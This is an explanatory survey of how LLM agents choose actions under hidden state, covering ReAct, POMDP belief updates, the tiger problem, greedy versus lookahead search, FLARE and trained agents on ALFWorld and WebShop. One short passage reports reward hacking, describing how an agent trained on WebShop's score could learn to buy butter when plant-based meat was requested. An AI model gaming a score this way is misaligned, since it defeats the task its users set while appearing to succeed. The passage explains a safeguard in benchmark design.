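# Locally plausible actions and the overall goal in LLM agents under uncertainty

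## Acting toward a goal when part of the world is hidden

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to continue text. An LLM agent is such a model run in a loop. It reads an observation, writes an action, and receives the next observation from the website, program or simulator it is working in. Developers use LLM agents to browse the web, repair software, run searches and steer robots. A task can take dozens of steps, and the agent has to choose each one before it knows how later ones will go.

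An LLM agent usually cannot see much of the information it needs to choose its next action. An agent told to put a pillow on an armchair may not know where the pillow is, and an agent shopping for a nightstand has not yet read the product pages. The task-relevant facts that the agent has not been shown are the hidden state. Under these conditions, LLM agents often take steps that fit the immediate situation but do not advance the task. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) describes decisions that "appear locally plausible but disregard the long-term task goal". Local plausibility is how fitting an action looks given the current observation and the instruction, before considering its later consequences. The terms for describing what is wrong with such a step are older than language models and come from operations research by way of robotics.

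### The agent loop and ReAct

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) calls the transcript of an agent's observations and actions so far, (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the agent's context, cₜ. It writes the agent's policy as π(aₜ | cₜ), the probability of each next action given that context. For an LLM agent, the policy is the model together with its prompt. The model can choose an action without predicting its consequences. An agent that chooses each action from its current context, without simulating what would follow, is a reactive agent. Xu and Fekri (2026) remark in *NeSyFS* that this kind of fast choice favours locally plausible actions.

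ReAct, the pattern on which many later agents build, extends the loop by letting the model write a thought, a short remark in ordinary language, before an action. Yao and colleagues enlarge the set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language, and a thought is an action drawn from L. Its only effect is to add text to the context, which partly determines the model's next output. It does not change the environment or return an observation. A thought can split the goal into parts, note that a drawer is empty, or recall that desk lamps tend to stand on desks.

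The original experiments prompted Google's PaLM-540B, a 2022 model, with only one or two worked examples. On household tasks, the best of six ReAct prompts succeeded 71% of the time, against 45% for the best prompt with the thoughts removed. On a shopping task, the figures were 40% and 30%. The cause of the gain is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes it mainly to how closely the worked examples resembled the test problems, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, disrupted the results. Yao and colleagues themselves saw a frequent failure on question-answering tasks, in which the model repeated its previous thoughts and actions and could not break out of the loop.

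A thought in ReAct may briefly simulate what comes next, but ReAct does not require this. A plain ReAct agent is therefore still a reactive agent, though it writes out a thought before acting.

### The POMDP

Judging whether one step serves a task better than another requires a model of the task. The standard model for acting when the state is partly hidden is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Much of the later literature follows the account in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). A POMDP has six parts, all of which the pillow task can illustrate.

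The first is a set of states S. A state is a complete description of the situation, including where every object is, which drawers are open and what the agent is holding. The second is a set of actions A. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. That probability is often 1 or 0, but Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, give the example of a "turn off lights" command that works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the lights on because of network delay or a system error. The reward function R(s, a) defines the task by assigning a number to taking action a in state s. For example, it might give a positive reward for putting the pillow on the armchair and no reward for leaving it on the floor.

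These four parts alone make a Markov decision process, in which the agent always knows the state. Under partial observability, each observation reveals only part of the state, so the model needs the other two parts: a set of possible observations Ω, and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. *TIDE* (2026), a diagnostic study of LLM agents, uses the same framework and treats the fully visible task as a special case.

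The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of its rewards over the whole run. A reward k steps away is usually multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

The model has no separate category for actions that gather information because, as Kaelbling and colleagues emphasize, in general every action both changes the world and provides information. A robot that stops to ask the way loses time, and one that drives on may crash and learn that it was in a dead end. The agent therefore weighs asking, looking and checking against its other options, and chooses them only if it expects the information to improve its later choices by more than it loses in getting it. The expected improvement, before subtracting that loss, is the value of information.

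### Four test environments

Most of the experiments on LLM agents under partial observability use a handful of text environments, all of which fit this mould.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns household chores from a robot simulator into text games. The agent first reads a list of the furniture in the room. After that, it reads only a description of where it is and what its last action did, or "Nothing happens" if the action failed. It replies with commands. The prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten kinds, such as going to a place, opening a container or heating an object. The agent is usually scored on whether it finished the chore.

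ScienceWorld, by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), simulates a house and its surroundings, with ten connected locations and 30 tasks from elementary-school science. The agent reads a description of the room, which omits the contents of closed containers, and can issue 25 types of command, from opening a cupboard to wiring up a battery. The score runs from 0 to 1 and includes credit for subgoals, so an agent testing whether a metal fork conducts electricity earns most of the score before it puts the fork in the correct answer box.

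*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the uncertainty in both environments as uncertainty about where the relevant objects are, with fewer candidate places in ScienceWorld. This is slightly incomplete for ScienceWorld, where the agent also doesn't know whether an unknown material conducts electricity and can find out only by building a circuit.

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives an agent a shopper's instruction in a mock online store with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. The agent sees one page at a time and can type a search query or click a button. The run ends when it buys something. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of the requested attributes, options and price limit that the purchase meets, multiplied by a factor for being the right type of product. Only a score of 1 counts as a success.

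TextWorld, by Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018), generates text adventure games to specification. The player reads about its current room and inventory, then types short commands such as "open chest". It earns points for completing quests, though some games give a reward only at the end. The language-model benchmark *BALROG* (2024) uses three TextWorld games: Treasure Hunter, The Cooking Game and Coin Collector.

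Côté and colleagues also give an example of why the latest observation is not enough to choose an action. A player enters a room and sees a locked blue chest. The sensible next move depends on whether the player picked up or saw a blue key some rooms ago, but the room's description is the same in either case. They conclude that such games "cannot be solved by learning a purely reactive controller", meaning a rule that maps the current text directly to a command. An LLM agent with its transcript in view is better placed, since the transcript includes any earlier mention of the key, but it still has to find that fact and work out what to do.

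### The belief state

How much of the past does an agent need? Acting on the latest observation alone means doing the same thing in every place that looks the same, and Kaelbling and colleagues note that fixed rules of this type tend to get trapped in loops. Keeping everything is safe but unwieldy. Their solution is a belief state b: a probability distribution over the possible hidden states, given everything the agent has done and seen so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

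b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability that the world is in s′ after the action, before taking the new observation into account. For each state the world might have been in, it multiplies the probability of that state by the probability that the action leads from there to s′. Multiplying the sum by O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o if action a led to s′, gives more weight to states that better explain the observation. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

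An example from the 1998 paper shows how an agent updates its belief. Four squares lie in a row, and the third from the left is the goal. The agent can recognise the goal when standing on it, but the other three squares look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into the end wall leaves the agent where it is. At the start the agent is equally likely to be on any of the three ordinary squares, so its belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). It moves east and does not see the goal, and the belief becomes (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). It moves east again, still without seeing the goal, and the belief becomes (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). Because failing to see the goal is also evidence, the agent now has good reason to think it is at the far right, beyond the goal, and should turn round. The arithmetic is simpler in ALFWorld because objects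 stay put. If a pillow is equally likely to be in three places and one of them turns out to be empty, the probability for each of the other two rises to one half.

A correct belief can replace the whole history because the agent needs only its current belief, its action and the new observation to compute its next belief. Two agents with the same belief face the same odds of everything that can happen next, even if their pasts are very different, so no further detail about the past could help either of them choose. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

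The guarantee assumes that the agent has the correct transition and observation functions and a sound starting belief. Builders of LLM agents rarely have these, and *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) treats learning them from experience as the main problem. An ordinary LLM agent has only the transcript and no explicit belief distribution.

Kaelbling and colleagues argue that storing only the most probable state, rather than the full distribution, is insufficient in general. It takes less computation, but the agent cannot tell whether its best guess is nearly certain or as likely to be wrong as right, so it cannot know when to stop and ask for directions.

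### Action value

With a belief in hand, each available action has a value. The action value Q(b, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a now, at belief b, and continuing as well as possible from there:

Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′)

The first term is the immediate reward, averaged over the states the world might be in. The second is the future value. Each observation o that the action might bring leads to an updated belief b′, and the second term averages V(b′), the value of the best action available at that belief, over those observations. Opening a drawer to look inside earns no immediate reward, so its value comes entirely from the second term, because the agent will choose better once it knows what is in the drawer. Local plausibility involves neither average, so an action can look reasonable while another has a much higher Q.

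### The tiger problem

The standard example has two hidden states. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other, and each arrangement is equally likely. The agent earns 10 points if it opens the treasure door and loses 100 if it opens the tiger's door. It can instead listen, which loses 1 point. It then hears a growl from the left or the right, and the growl comes from the tiger's true side 85% of the time.

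At even odds, opening a door has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, so listening is clearly better. Suppose the agent listens once and hears a growl on the left. The right-hand door is now safe with probability 0.85, but opening it still has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. That door is the most likely place for the treasure and fits all the evidence so far, so an agent that describes the situation in words will naturally write that the tiger is probably on the left and that it should open the right-hand door.

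A second growl on the left raises the probability to 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and the expected reward for opening the right-hand door is then about +6.7. A growl on the right instead would cancel the first and return the agent to even odds. The belief depends only on how many more growls come from one side than the other, so 26 on the left and 24 on the right lead to the same belief as two on the left and none on the right.

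| Lead in growls | Probability that the favoured door is safe | Value of opening it now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

The favoured door is the same in the last three rows. The second growl leaves the guess about the tiger unchanged, but it turns acting on that guess from an expected loss into an expected gain. An agent that stores only the guess cannot distinguish these two situations.

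At a lead of one, the agent can instead keep listening. In a single round that ends when a door opens, with no discounting, an agent that has heard one growl and listens until one side leads by two will need 1.7 more listens on average. It will finish about 5 points ahead on average, after the points deducted for those listens. The best policy does at least as well, so opening the plausible door after one growl gives up at least 11 points on average.

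In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues solve, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and the game continues. The best long-run rule, starting from even odds, is to listen until the tiger has been heard behind one door two more times than behind the other. If hearing is only 65% accurate, the required lead rises to five. The best lead also depends on whether listening delays further treasure. In the single undiscounted round it doesn't, so waiting for a lead of three is better than waiting for two, with expected scores from the start of 5.2 and 4.0 points respectively.

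Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on this door problem. In one condition, the model was given only the latest growl. It opened a door at once in all 40 episodes, without listening again. It found the treasure in 32 of them (80%), but its mean return was −12. In the other condition, a separate program computed the exact belief, and the model was given that instead. It then listened an average of 1.45 times before opening a door, found the treasure in 38 of 40 episodes, and had a mean return of +3.06.

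The evidence for a change in behaviour is stronger than the evidence for a change in score. The 95% interval around +3.06 runs from −4.41 to 8.24, and when Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the same configuration again on 25 episodes, the mean return was −9.23, although the model still listened 1.28 times on average. Each tiger loses the model 100 points, so a couple more or fewer can change the mean by that much. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the first condition, because its printed prompt does not mention that hearing is 85% accurate, and a model that assumes growls are reliable has good reason to open the door.

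### What counts as a misaligned step

A misaligned step is an action with lower value for the task than another available action, given the information the agent had. Formally, action a is misaligned at belief b if Q(b, a) < Q(b, a′) for some other available action a′. Here b is the belief that a correct update would produce from everything the agent had seen and been told, which may differ from the agent's own belief. If b were the agent's own belief, an action that was best under a mistaken belief would never count as misaligned.

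The definition covers trivial cases as well as disastrous ones, so the size of the gap matters. It also assumes that the agent acts well afterwards. Listening again is the better step because a competent agent will use the second growl, but an agent certain to ignore it would lose a point and gain nothing.

Outside toy problems, nobody can compute Q exactly. Benchmarks mostly report whether the whole run reached the goal, which is how *TIDE* defines its reward. A run can succeed despite several misaligned steps, or fail without any. In the repeated game, an agent that opens a door at a lead of two has chosen correctly, but it will still find the tiger about 3% of the time. GPT-4o found the treasure 32 times, but if the model had information on how reliable the growls were, opening the door was a bad decision each time.

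Lin and colleagues list incomplete and ambiguous instructions as a separate cause of agent error. WebShop has a mild version of this problem. An instruction written with one particular red shirt in mind may specify only "I want a red shirt", and any red shirt then earns full marks. An agent that buys a different red shirt from the one intended has still followed the instruction. What counts as misaligned changes if the agent can ask the user questions. Lin and colleagues recommend active clarification, and when the ambiguity is serious and asking takes little effort, going ahead without asking is itself a misaligned step.

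Reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, is nearly the opposite of a misaligned step as the term is used here. A misaligned step loses reward even when the reward accurately represents the task. Yao and colleagues had to guard against reward hacking when they designed the WebShop score. Butter and plant-based meat can both be "cruelty-free", "non-GMO" and sold in packs of two, so if the score only counted matching features, butter could get full marks when the shopper had asked for plant-based meat. Their product-type factor lowers the score in such cases. Without it, an agent trained on the score might learn to buy butter because the purchase would earn a high reward.

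"Misaligned" here also does not imply that the agent has goals different from its developers', although it often does in AI safety. The agent that opens the door after one growl is seeking the treasure, as instructed, and it need not have undergone goal drift, the gradual departure from an assigned goal over a long run.

An agent can open the wrong door for several reasons, and they call for different remedies. Its belief may be wrong because it miscounts the growls or treats a single growl as proof. Or it may know that the odds are 85 to 15 but fail to see that the information from listening again is worth the penalty.

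A third is commitment, the number of steps an agent fixes in advance on assumptions it has not checked. If an agent decides at the outset to listen twice and then open the door that the last growl suggests is safe, the two growls will disagree about a quarter of the time, leaving it with an even chance of opening the wrong door. Over a single round, that plan has an expected score of −8.5 points, compared with about +4 for listening until one side has two more growls than the other.

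The fourth is horizon, or how far ahead the agent looks, and it does not explain the one-growl mistake. At a probability of 0.85, even an agent that cares only about the next reward should listen, since −1 beats −6.5. A short horizon can cause mistakes elsewhere in the problem. Suppose two steps remain, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening, and the agent is 95% sure of the safe door. Opening now earns 4.5 points on average, while listening loses 1 point, so a short-sighted agent opens. But it then no longer knows where the tiger is, and its best use of the last step is to listen, which brings the average total to 3.5. Listening first, then opening only if the new growl agrees, averages 6.1.

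The last cause is that the agent doesn't use what it knows. It may open the door even though its written thoughts or the network's internal activity already represent listening as the better action.

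## Choosing the step that looks best now

An agent that ranks actions by how good each one looks now can miss its goal even when it sees everything that matters. It may choose an attractive step that leads nowhere over a less attractive one that leads to the goal. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) isolates this cause by removing uncertainty from the environment. The agents see the whole state, each action has a single known result, and the agent can score each step before taking it. Any remaining mistakes come from the score or from how the agent uses it.

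They model step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest local score:

π(s) = argmaxₐ r̂(s, a, T(s, a))

Here T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to, r̂ is the score for that one step, and argmaxₐ means "the action a that makes this largest". The formula leaves out the second term of the action value Q, which is the value of what comes afterwards. For an LLM agent, the local score is something like the model's estimate of how well a step fits, which is local plausibility. The mathematics applies to any agent that chooses this way, but whether language models do is an empirical question.

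### Three propositions on a small graph

Suppose an agent at a starting point can move to X or to Y, and one further move from either place ends the task.

| First move | Local score | Reward for first move | Reward for second move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To X | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To Y | 0.4 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The first proposition is that a greedy policy can fall short of the best one by any amount. On this graph, the greedy policy moves to X because 0.9 is more than 0.4, and finishes with nothing. Raising the second reward from 100 to a million would not change its choice, because the local score doesn't depend on that reward.

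A natural remedy is beam search, which keeps several partial routes, extends each by a step, and retains the few with the highest accumulated local scores. The second proposition is that no fixed number of routes is enough for every graph. A beam with room for two routes keeps both X and Y. But if a second dead end also scores 0.9, the two dead ends fill the beam, and the search drops Y before counting the 100. A beam of eight fails in the same way when there are eight such dead ends. On any particular graph, a wide enough beam will keep Y, but this only helps if the ranking eventually counts the 100.

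The third proposition is that lookahead can succeed where both of these fail. An agent that simulates each first move and the move after it gets totals of 0 and 100, so it chooses Y.

Wang and colleagues state this last result for "even one-step lookahead", but they define one step inconsistently. The formula in their appendix adds up the first k rewards. At k = 1 the sum is just r̂(s, a, T(s, a)), which is the greedy rule. Both moves on the graph would then score 0, and because the appendix breaks ties by local score, the agent would go to X. In the proof, the agent goes to Y because the reward for the second move is also added, which the formula would count as k = 2. So the proof supports only the weaker claim that counting two rewards beats counting one when the prize comes second.

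The first proposition still matters if the local score is the true immediate reward. If moving to X earns 1 point immediately and moving to Y earns nothing at first, a greedy agent moves to X and misses the 100 points it could have reached through Y.

An agent that looks several steps ahead can still miss rewards just beyond its lookahead. In a task of H steps, a policy that looks k steps ahead can lose at least R × ⌊(H − 1) ÷ (k + 1)⌋, where R is the largest single reward and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The proof uses a task that places each reward one step beyond the lookahead. In such a task with 21 steps, rewards of 1 point and a lookahead of three steps, the agent loses 5 points.

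These propositions all describe worst cases, and they depend on a score that leaves out the future. If the local score were equal to Q, greedy choice would be optimal, because Q already includes everything that follows. Wang and colleagues explicitly do not assume that the two are equal. The propositions therefore show what can go wrong with a short-sighted score, but they do not show that an agent has to search before every step.

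### Myopic traps in knowledge graphs

To see how often this happens in practice, Wang and colleagues had agents answer questions using Freebase, a database in which people, places and things are nodes and the relations between them are links. Suppose an agent must find the city where the director of *Casablanca* was born. One link from the film's node leads directly to a city, but it is the city where the story is set. The useful link leads to the director, Michael Curtiz, whose node links to Budapest. Each agent received a part of the graph that was certain to contain a route to the answer.

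In these experiments, a myopic trap is a first step that has one of the highest local scores but leaves the answer unreachable, or much further away than another available step would. The table gives averages over three sets of questions. The lookahead agent simulated two steps, and FLARE is the paper's own method.

| Measure | Single step (greedy) | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
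| Chose a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Lookahead has the better trap rate partly because of how traps are defined. Only steps near the top of the local ranking can count as traps, so any method that departs from that ranking will tend to avoid them. Even an agent that picked links at random from a long list would do well on this measure. The 55.6% figure does still show that the step with the best local score was often a bad one.

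The beam search figure is harder to interpret. Beam search chose traps more often than the greedy agent but answered more questions correctly, perhaps because it kept other routes open. Wang and colleagues attribute its high trap rate to adding up local scores. But by their definitions, the two-step lookahead also adds up local scores, so the definitions alone don't explain why beam search chose traps three times as often.

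Accuracy is better evidence that looking ahead helped, because it does not depend on the definition of a trap. On ComplexWebQuestions, whose questions typically need two to four links, average accuracy over four models and two agent frameworks was 59.8% for single-step choice, 63.3% for beam search, 66.5% for lookahead and 71.8% for FLARE. Across the three question sets and two frameworks, Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat the much larger GPT-4o with single-step choice in five of six comparisons and trailed by 0.1 points in the other.

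Wang and colleagues also chose the first step for every method. The methods performed about equally well when that step was correct, and all of them failed when it was a trap. This suggests that the first choice accounts for most of the difference between the methods. However, some traps make the answer unreachable by definition, so no method could have recovered from those. The first step may also matter less in tasks with dozens of steps than in these short questions.

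### FLARE and earlier tree search

FLARE stands for "Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation". It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, which builds a tree of possible futures by simulating one route at a time. Before each real action, it repeats the first five of these steps 16 times:

1. Starting from the current state, the program follows branches it has already explored. At each state it takes the action with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N(s) ÷ (N(s, a) + 1)). Here Q is the average score of earlier routes through that action, N(s, a) is the number of those routes, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and c is 1.4.
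2. When it reaches a state it has not yet expanded, a language model proposes up to eight actions to consider there.
3. The program works out where the actions lead, up to three actions deep.
4. A language model compares several simulated routes and scores each one as a whole. If a route closely resembles one it has scored before, the program reuses the old score.
5. The program passes the score back to every action on the route, updating each one's average.
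6. After the last simulation, the agent takes the first action with the highest average. It then searches again from the state it actually reaches.

The formula in the first step balances trying promising actions against trying rarely tried ones. Suppose one action has an average of 0.6 over six routes, and another has 0.5 over two. The formula gives them totals of about 1.36 and 1.67, so the next simulation tries the second action even though its average is lower. The program uses these totals only to decide which futures to examine, and makes its final choice from the averages alone.

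Passing scores back corrects the mistake on the small graph, because once a simulated route has found the 100, the move to Y gets credit for it regardless of its local score. Taking only one action before searching again limits the damage from a bad evaluation. How far an agent should commit to a plan is a large, separate question.

FLARE's search takes extra computation. With Llama 3.1 8B, it used about 21,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) on average. Without the limit on candidate actions, it needed about 61,000 to reach the same accuracy. Wang and colleagues also read 50 failed runs for each method on each question set. Short-sighted early steps were the main cause of failure for single-step choice and beam search, while FLARE mostly failed by looping or stopping too soon.

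Most of FLARE's components appeared in earlier work. Reasoning via Planning (RAP), from 2023, used a language model both to propose steps and to predict the states they would lead to, and ran a Monte Carlo tree search over those predictions. Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) added feedback from the environment and written self-criticism. On GrailQA, the third question set, RAP scored 49.7% and LATS 58.1%, against 92.0% for the best version of FLARE. Most of that gap has little to do with search, because Plan-on-Graph, the question-answering framework that version runs on, already scored 84.7% without FLARE.

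*Reason for Future, Act for Now* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RAFA, an agent that also plans a long sequence of actions but takes only the first before planning again. To make each plan, a language model estimates how the environment works from a record of what has happened, and the agent adds the result of each action to that record. Liu and colleagues contrast RAFA with Reflexion, an earlier agent that learns from written comments on its own mistakes but, as they describe it, revises only the current action. They also prove that RAFA's total shortfall against the best policy grows no faster than the square root of the number of interactions, so the average shortfall per step shrinks. The proof assumes, roughly, that the language model learns from the record as a correct Bayesian reasoner would.

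### Agents that have learned to score consequences

A model can take the future into account without running a search. If developers train it on whether whole runs succeed, it can learn to favour early actions that tend to lead to success later. The local score then moves closer to Q, so greedy choice becomes less short-sighted.

Wang and colleagues tested agents on 200 tasks in ALFWorld, the text version of household chores. ReAct alone succeeded on 61.3%, ReAct with FLARE on 77.8%, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which writes out its thinking before it acts, on 77.4%. The gap of 0.4 points between the last two is less than one task. The trained policy and FLARE therefore did equally well on this test, even though Wang and colleagues classify the policy as having "partial" lookahead and argue that coherent planning needs an explicit search that can revise early choices.

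Newer trained agents score well above both. In *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) reached 93.7% on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and 96.3% with a 7-billion-parameter version. With ReAct prompting and no training, the same two models scored 12.8% and 31.2%. The trained agents write some reasoning before each action, are given only the two most recent steps of the interaction, and do no tree search.

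The training method builds consequences into the score. The model attempts each task eight times. Where it took two different actions in matching situations, the program compares how often the runs containing each action succeeded and adjusts the model towards the better one. The success rate after an action is a rough estimate of its action value, although it can rest on a single run. Zhang and colleagues match situations by progress as well as appearance, because the right action at the same countertop may differ before and after the agent has moved the object it needs. Matching by progress added only 1.0 and 1.5 points to a baseline that already learned from outcomes.

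*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) reported 86.7% and 90.8% for the two model sizes. With the smaller model, *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reached 95.0% with eight training attempts per task and 97.7% with sixteen. These percentages are not strictly comparable with FLARE's, since the models and test tasks differ. The trained agents had also practised in ALFWorld, and what they learned there may not carry over to a new environment. Still, the results are strong evidence that a step-by-step agent can succeed at long tasks without searching while it acts.

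A model might also account for the future by reasoning at length. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated planning problems with every fact and rule stated, and used a program to check the finished plans. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best specialised planner solved 234. The older GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Some of the newer models' valid plans ran to more than 200 steps, which would be hard to explain if the models just picked whichever step looked best next.

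Solving a planning problem does not always require much search. In Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the goal from scratch. This safe routine was enough because any valid plan counted. Results were mixed on puzzles with irreversible moves. In Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, Gemini solved 15 of 45 problems and the best planner overall solved 22. In Floortile, where robots can paint themselves into dead ends, Gemini solved 25 and the planner solved 21.

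There is also direct evidence that models can write out future moves but make little use of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied four-in-a-row, a board game with no hidden information. From 9,696 reasoning traces by 14 models, they extracted the moves and replies each model had considered. They then used two rules to predict the model's choice. One passed values back from the deepest positions in the trace, assuming best play by both sides. The other scored only the position right after each candidate move. This short-sighted rule predicted better for every model they analysed. When the rules disagreed and only one was right, the short-sighted rule was right 1,236 times and the deeper one 512 times.

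A follow-up experiment used three models. Deleting all the reasoning about the chosen move, along with the closing statement of the decision, changed the move in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate result lowered the rate to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference.

The experiment does not rule out all planning, because it left in place the opening of each trace, where the model scans the board for threats, and because a paragraph about an immediate result may summarize deeper thinking. Chen and colleagues suggest that the short-sightedness could be sensible, since a model that predicts distant positions badly may do better to ignore them. They tested only one game, and only models whose full reasoning is visible.

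These results make greedy choice a reasonable description of some models on some tasks, but not of language models in general. Training on outcomes can remove much of this greedy behavior.

### When the search relies on guesses

The quality of a search is limited by its predictions and the scores it gives them. To measure how accurate the scores must be, Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, took an evaluator that had access to the correct answers and reversed some of its scores. On database queries and school mathematics problems, they compared tree search with a much simpler method that writes several complete answers and picks the highest-scoring one. Tree search did worse than the simpler method when the evaluator was right at most 80% of the time. It did better only when the evaluator was right about 90% of the time, and it was at least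 10 to 20 times slower.

Part of the reason is that a search gives a faulty evaluator many chances to be wrong. Suppose one route is good, seven are bad, and the evaluator independently overrates each bad route 10% of the time. It will then overrate at least one bad route in 52% of cases. Once the evaluator mistakenly gives an incomplete answer a high score, the search tends to keep building on that answer and hardly explores the alternatives.

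The language models in that study are now old, so their unaided accuracy as evaluators is a poor guide to that of current models. Their improvement with real feedback is a more lasting result. On the harder set of database queries, the open model CodeLlama-13B could tell a correct query from a wrong one 49% of the time, which is about chance. Extra training raised this to 62%. Without that training, the model reached 80% when it could see whether each query ran and what it returned.

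Even perfect predictions are not enough if the agent uses them badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that can read images test actions in an exact copy of the environment before acting for real. The tasks included navigation, robot manipulation and Sokoban. Average success fell for six of the models, stayed the same for one, and rose by only one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Llama 4 Maverick used the copy in almost every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Requiring the models to simulate before acting made the results even worse.

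The main difference from FLARE is that the models Qian and colleagues tested had to run the search themselves. In FLARE, a program decides which futures to simulate, averages the scores and selects the action. The tested models worked from a growing transcript of real and imagined results, and they often went in circles or kept planning without making progress. This fits the four-in-a-row results, in which models wrote down future positions but did not use the values of those positions to choose the first move.

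Deeper search alone cannot solve the problem of hidden state. In ALFWorld, a simulation with the game's true rules and contents would show the agent what is in a closed drawer, so the task would no longer be partially observable. Without that information, a model has to predict what is in the drawer. Wang and colleagues say their study does not address partial observability, though they expect the same principles to apply.

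In the tiger problem, even a perfect search can choose badly if it treats a guess as fact. After one growl from the left, the tiger is behind the left-hand door with probability 0.85. If a program assumes the tiger is there and searches from that state, opening the right-hand door earns 10 points, while listening again and then opening it earns 9. Opening at once scores higher at any search depth, because listening cannot reveal anything the program has not already assumed. In reality, opening the door at that point loses 6.5 points on average. For listening again to score higher, the search has to include both possible locations of the tiger, for instance by planning over samples of possible futures weighted by their probability.

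## Reasoning that loses track of the state and the goal

To predict the result of an action, an agent has to know where it is, what it is holding and where it has already looked. In a text environment, the transcript usually contains these facts, but an agent can still write a thought that contradicts them and then act on it. Kim and colleagues trace many failures of ReAct agents to such thoughts. Their remedy, ReflAct, changes the prompt so that the agent describes its situation in relation to the goal before each action.

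### How a thought steers the next action

Kim and colleagues first tested how a thought affects an agent's next action. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the ALFWorld chore of heating an apple and putting it in the bin. At the point where the agent had the apple and had just opened an empty microwave, they compared the probabilities of its next actions with different thoughts and with none. With no thought, the model gave a high probability to heating the apple and some to putting it down or going elsewhere. A thought about heating the apple concentrated the probability on suitable actions. A thought about cooling it in the microwave made unsuitable actions more likely, and so did an irrelevant thought about having eaten a hot dog that morning.

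They then measured this narrowing over 134 ALFWorld tasks, using the entropy of the next action:

H = −Σₐ π(a | c) log π(a | c)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of one action and rises as the probability spreads over more actions. Average entropy was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with ReAct. If these figures use the natural logarithm, they are equivalent to an even choice among about 3.4 actions without thoughts and about 1.35 with ReAct.

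Lower entropy means a more confident choice, but not necessarily a better one. Part of the drop is automatic, because a ReAct thought often names the next action. Suppose a model without thoughts is equally likely to go to either of two cabinets. If it first writes a thought that names one of them at random, and then follows that thought, the entropy of the action falls from 0.69 to 0. The model is no better at choosing, because it still picks the cabinet at random when it writes the thought. The measurement is better evidence that actions follow thoughts closely, which means that choosing well depends heavily on the thought being right.

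A wrong thought can therefore be worse than no thought. With both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, the ReAct agent failed some tasks that the agent without thoughts completed. Chance may explain some of these cases, since any two imperfect agents will fail on partly different tasks. Thoughts still helped on average. GPT-4o completed 76.1% of the ALFWorld tasks without them and 85.1% with ReAct.

### A searched cabinet and a cup of lead

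In one failed run, the agent had to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop. It opened cabinet 1, found a soap bottle, picked it up, and put it back because it needed a soap bar. It then decided to go to cabinet 1 again and check for one. It was already there, so the environment returned "Nothing happens". The agent wrote that its action had been invalid, but then tried the same action again and never got out of the loop.

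The agent had already seen everything in cabinet 1, so it could neither find the soap nor gain new information by going back. The step was misaligned but locally plausible, since a cabinet is a sensible place to look for soap.

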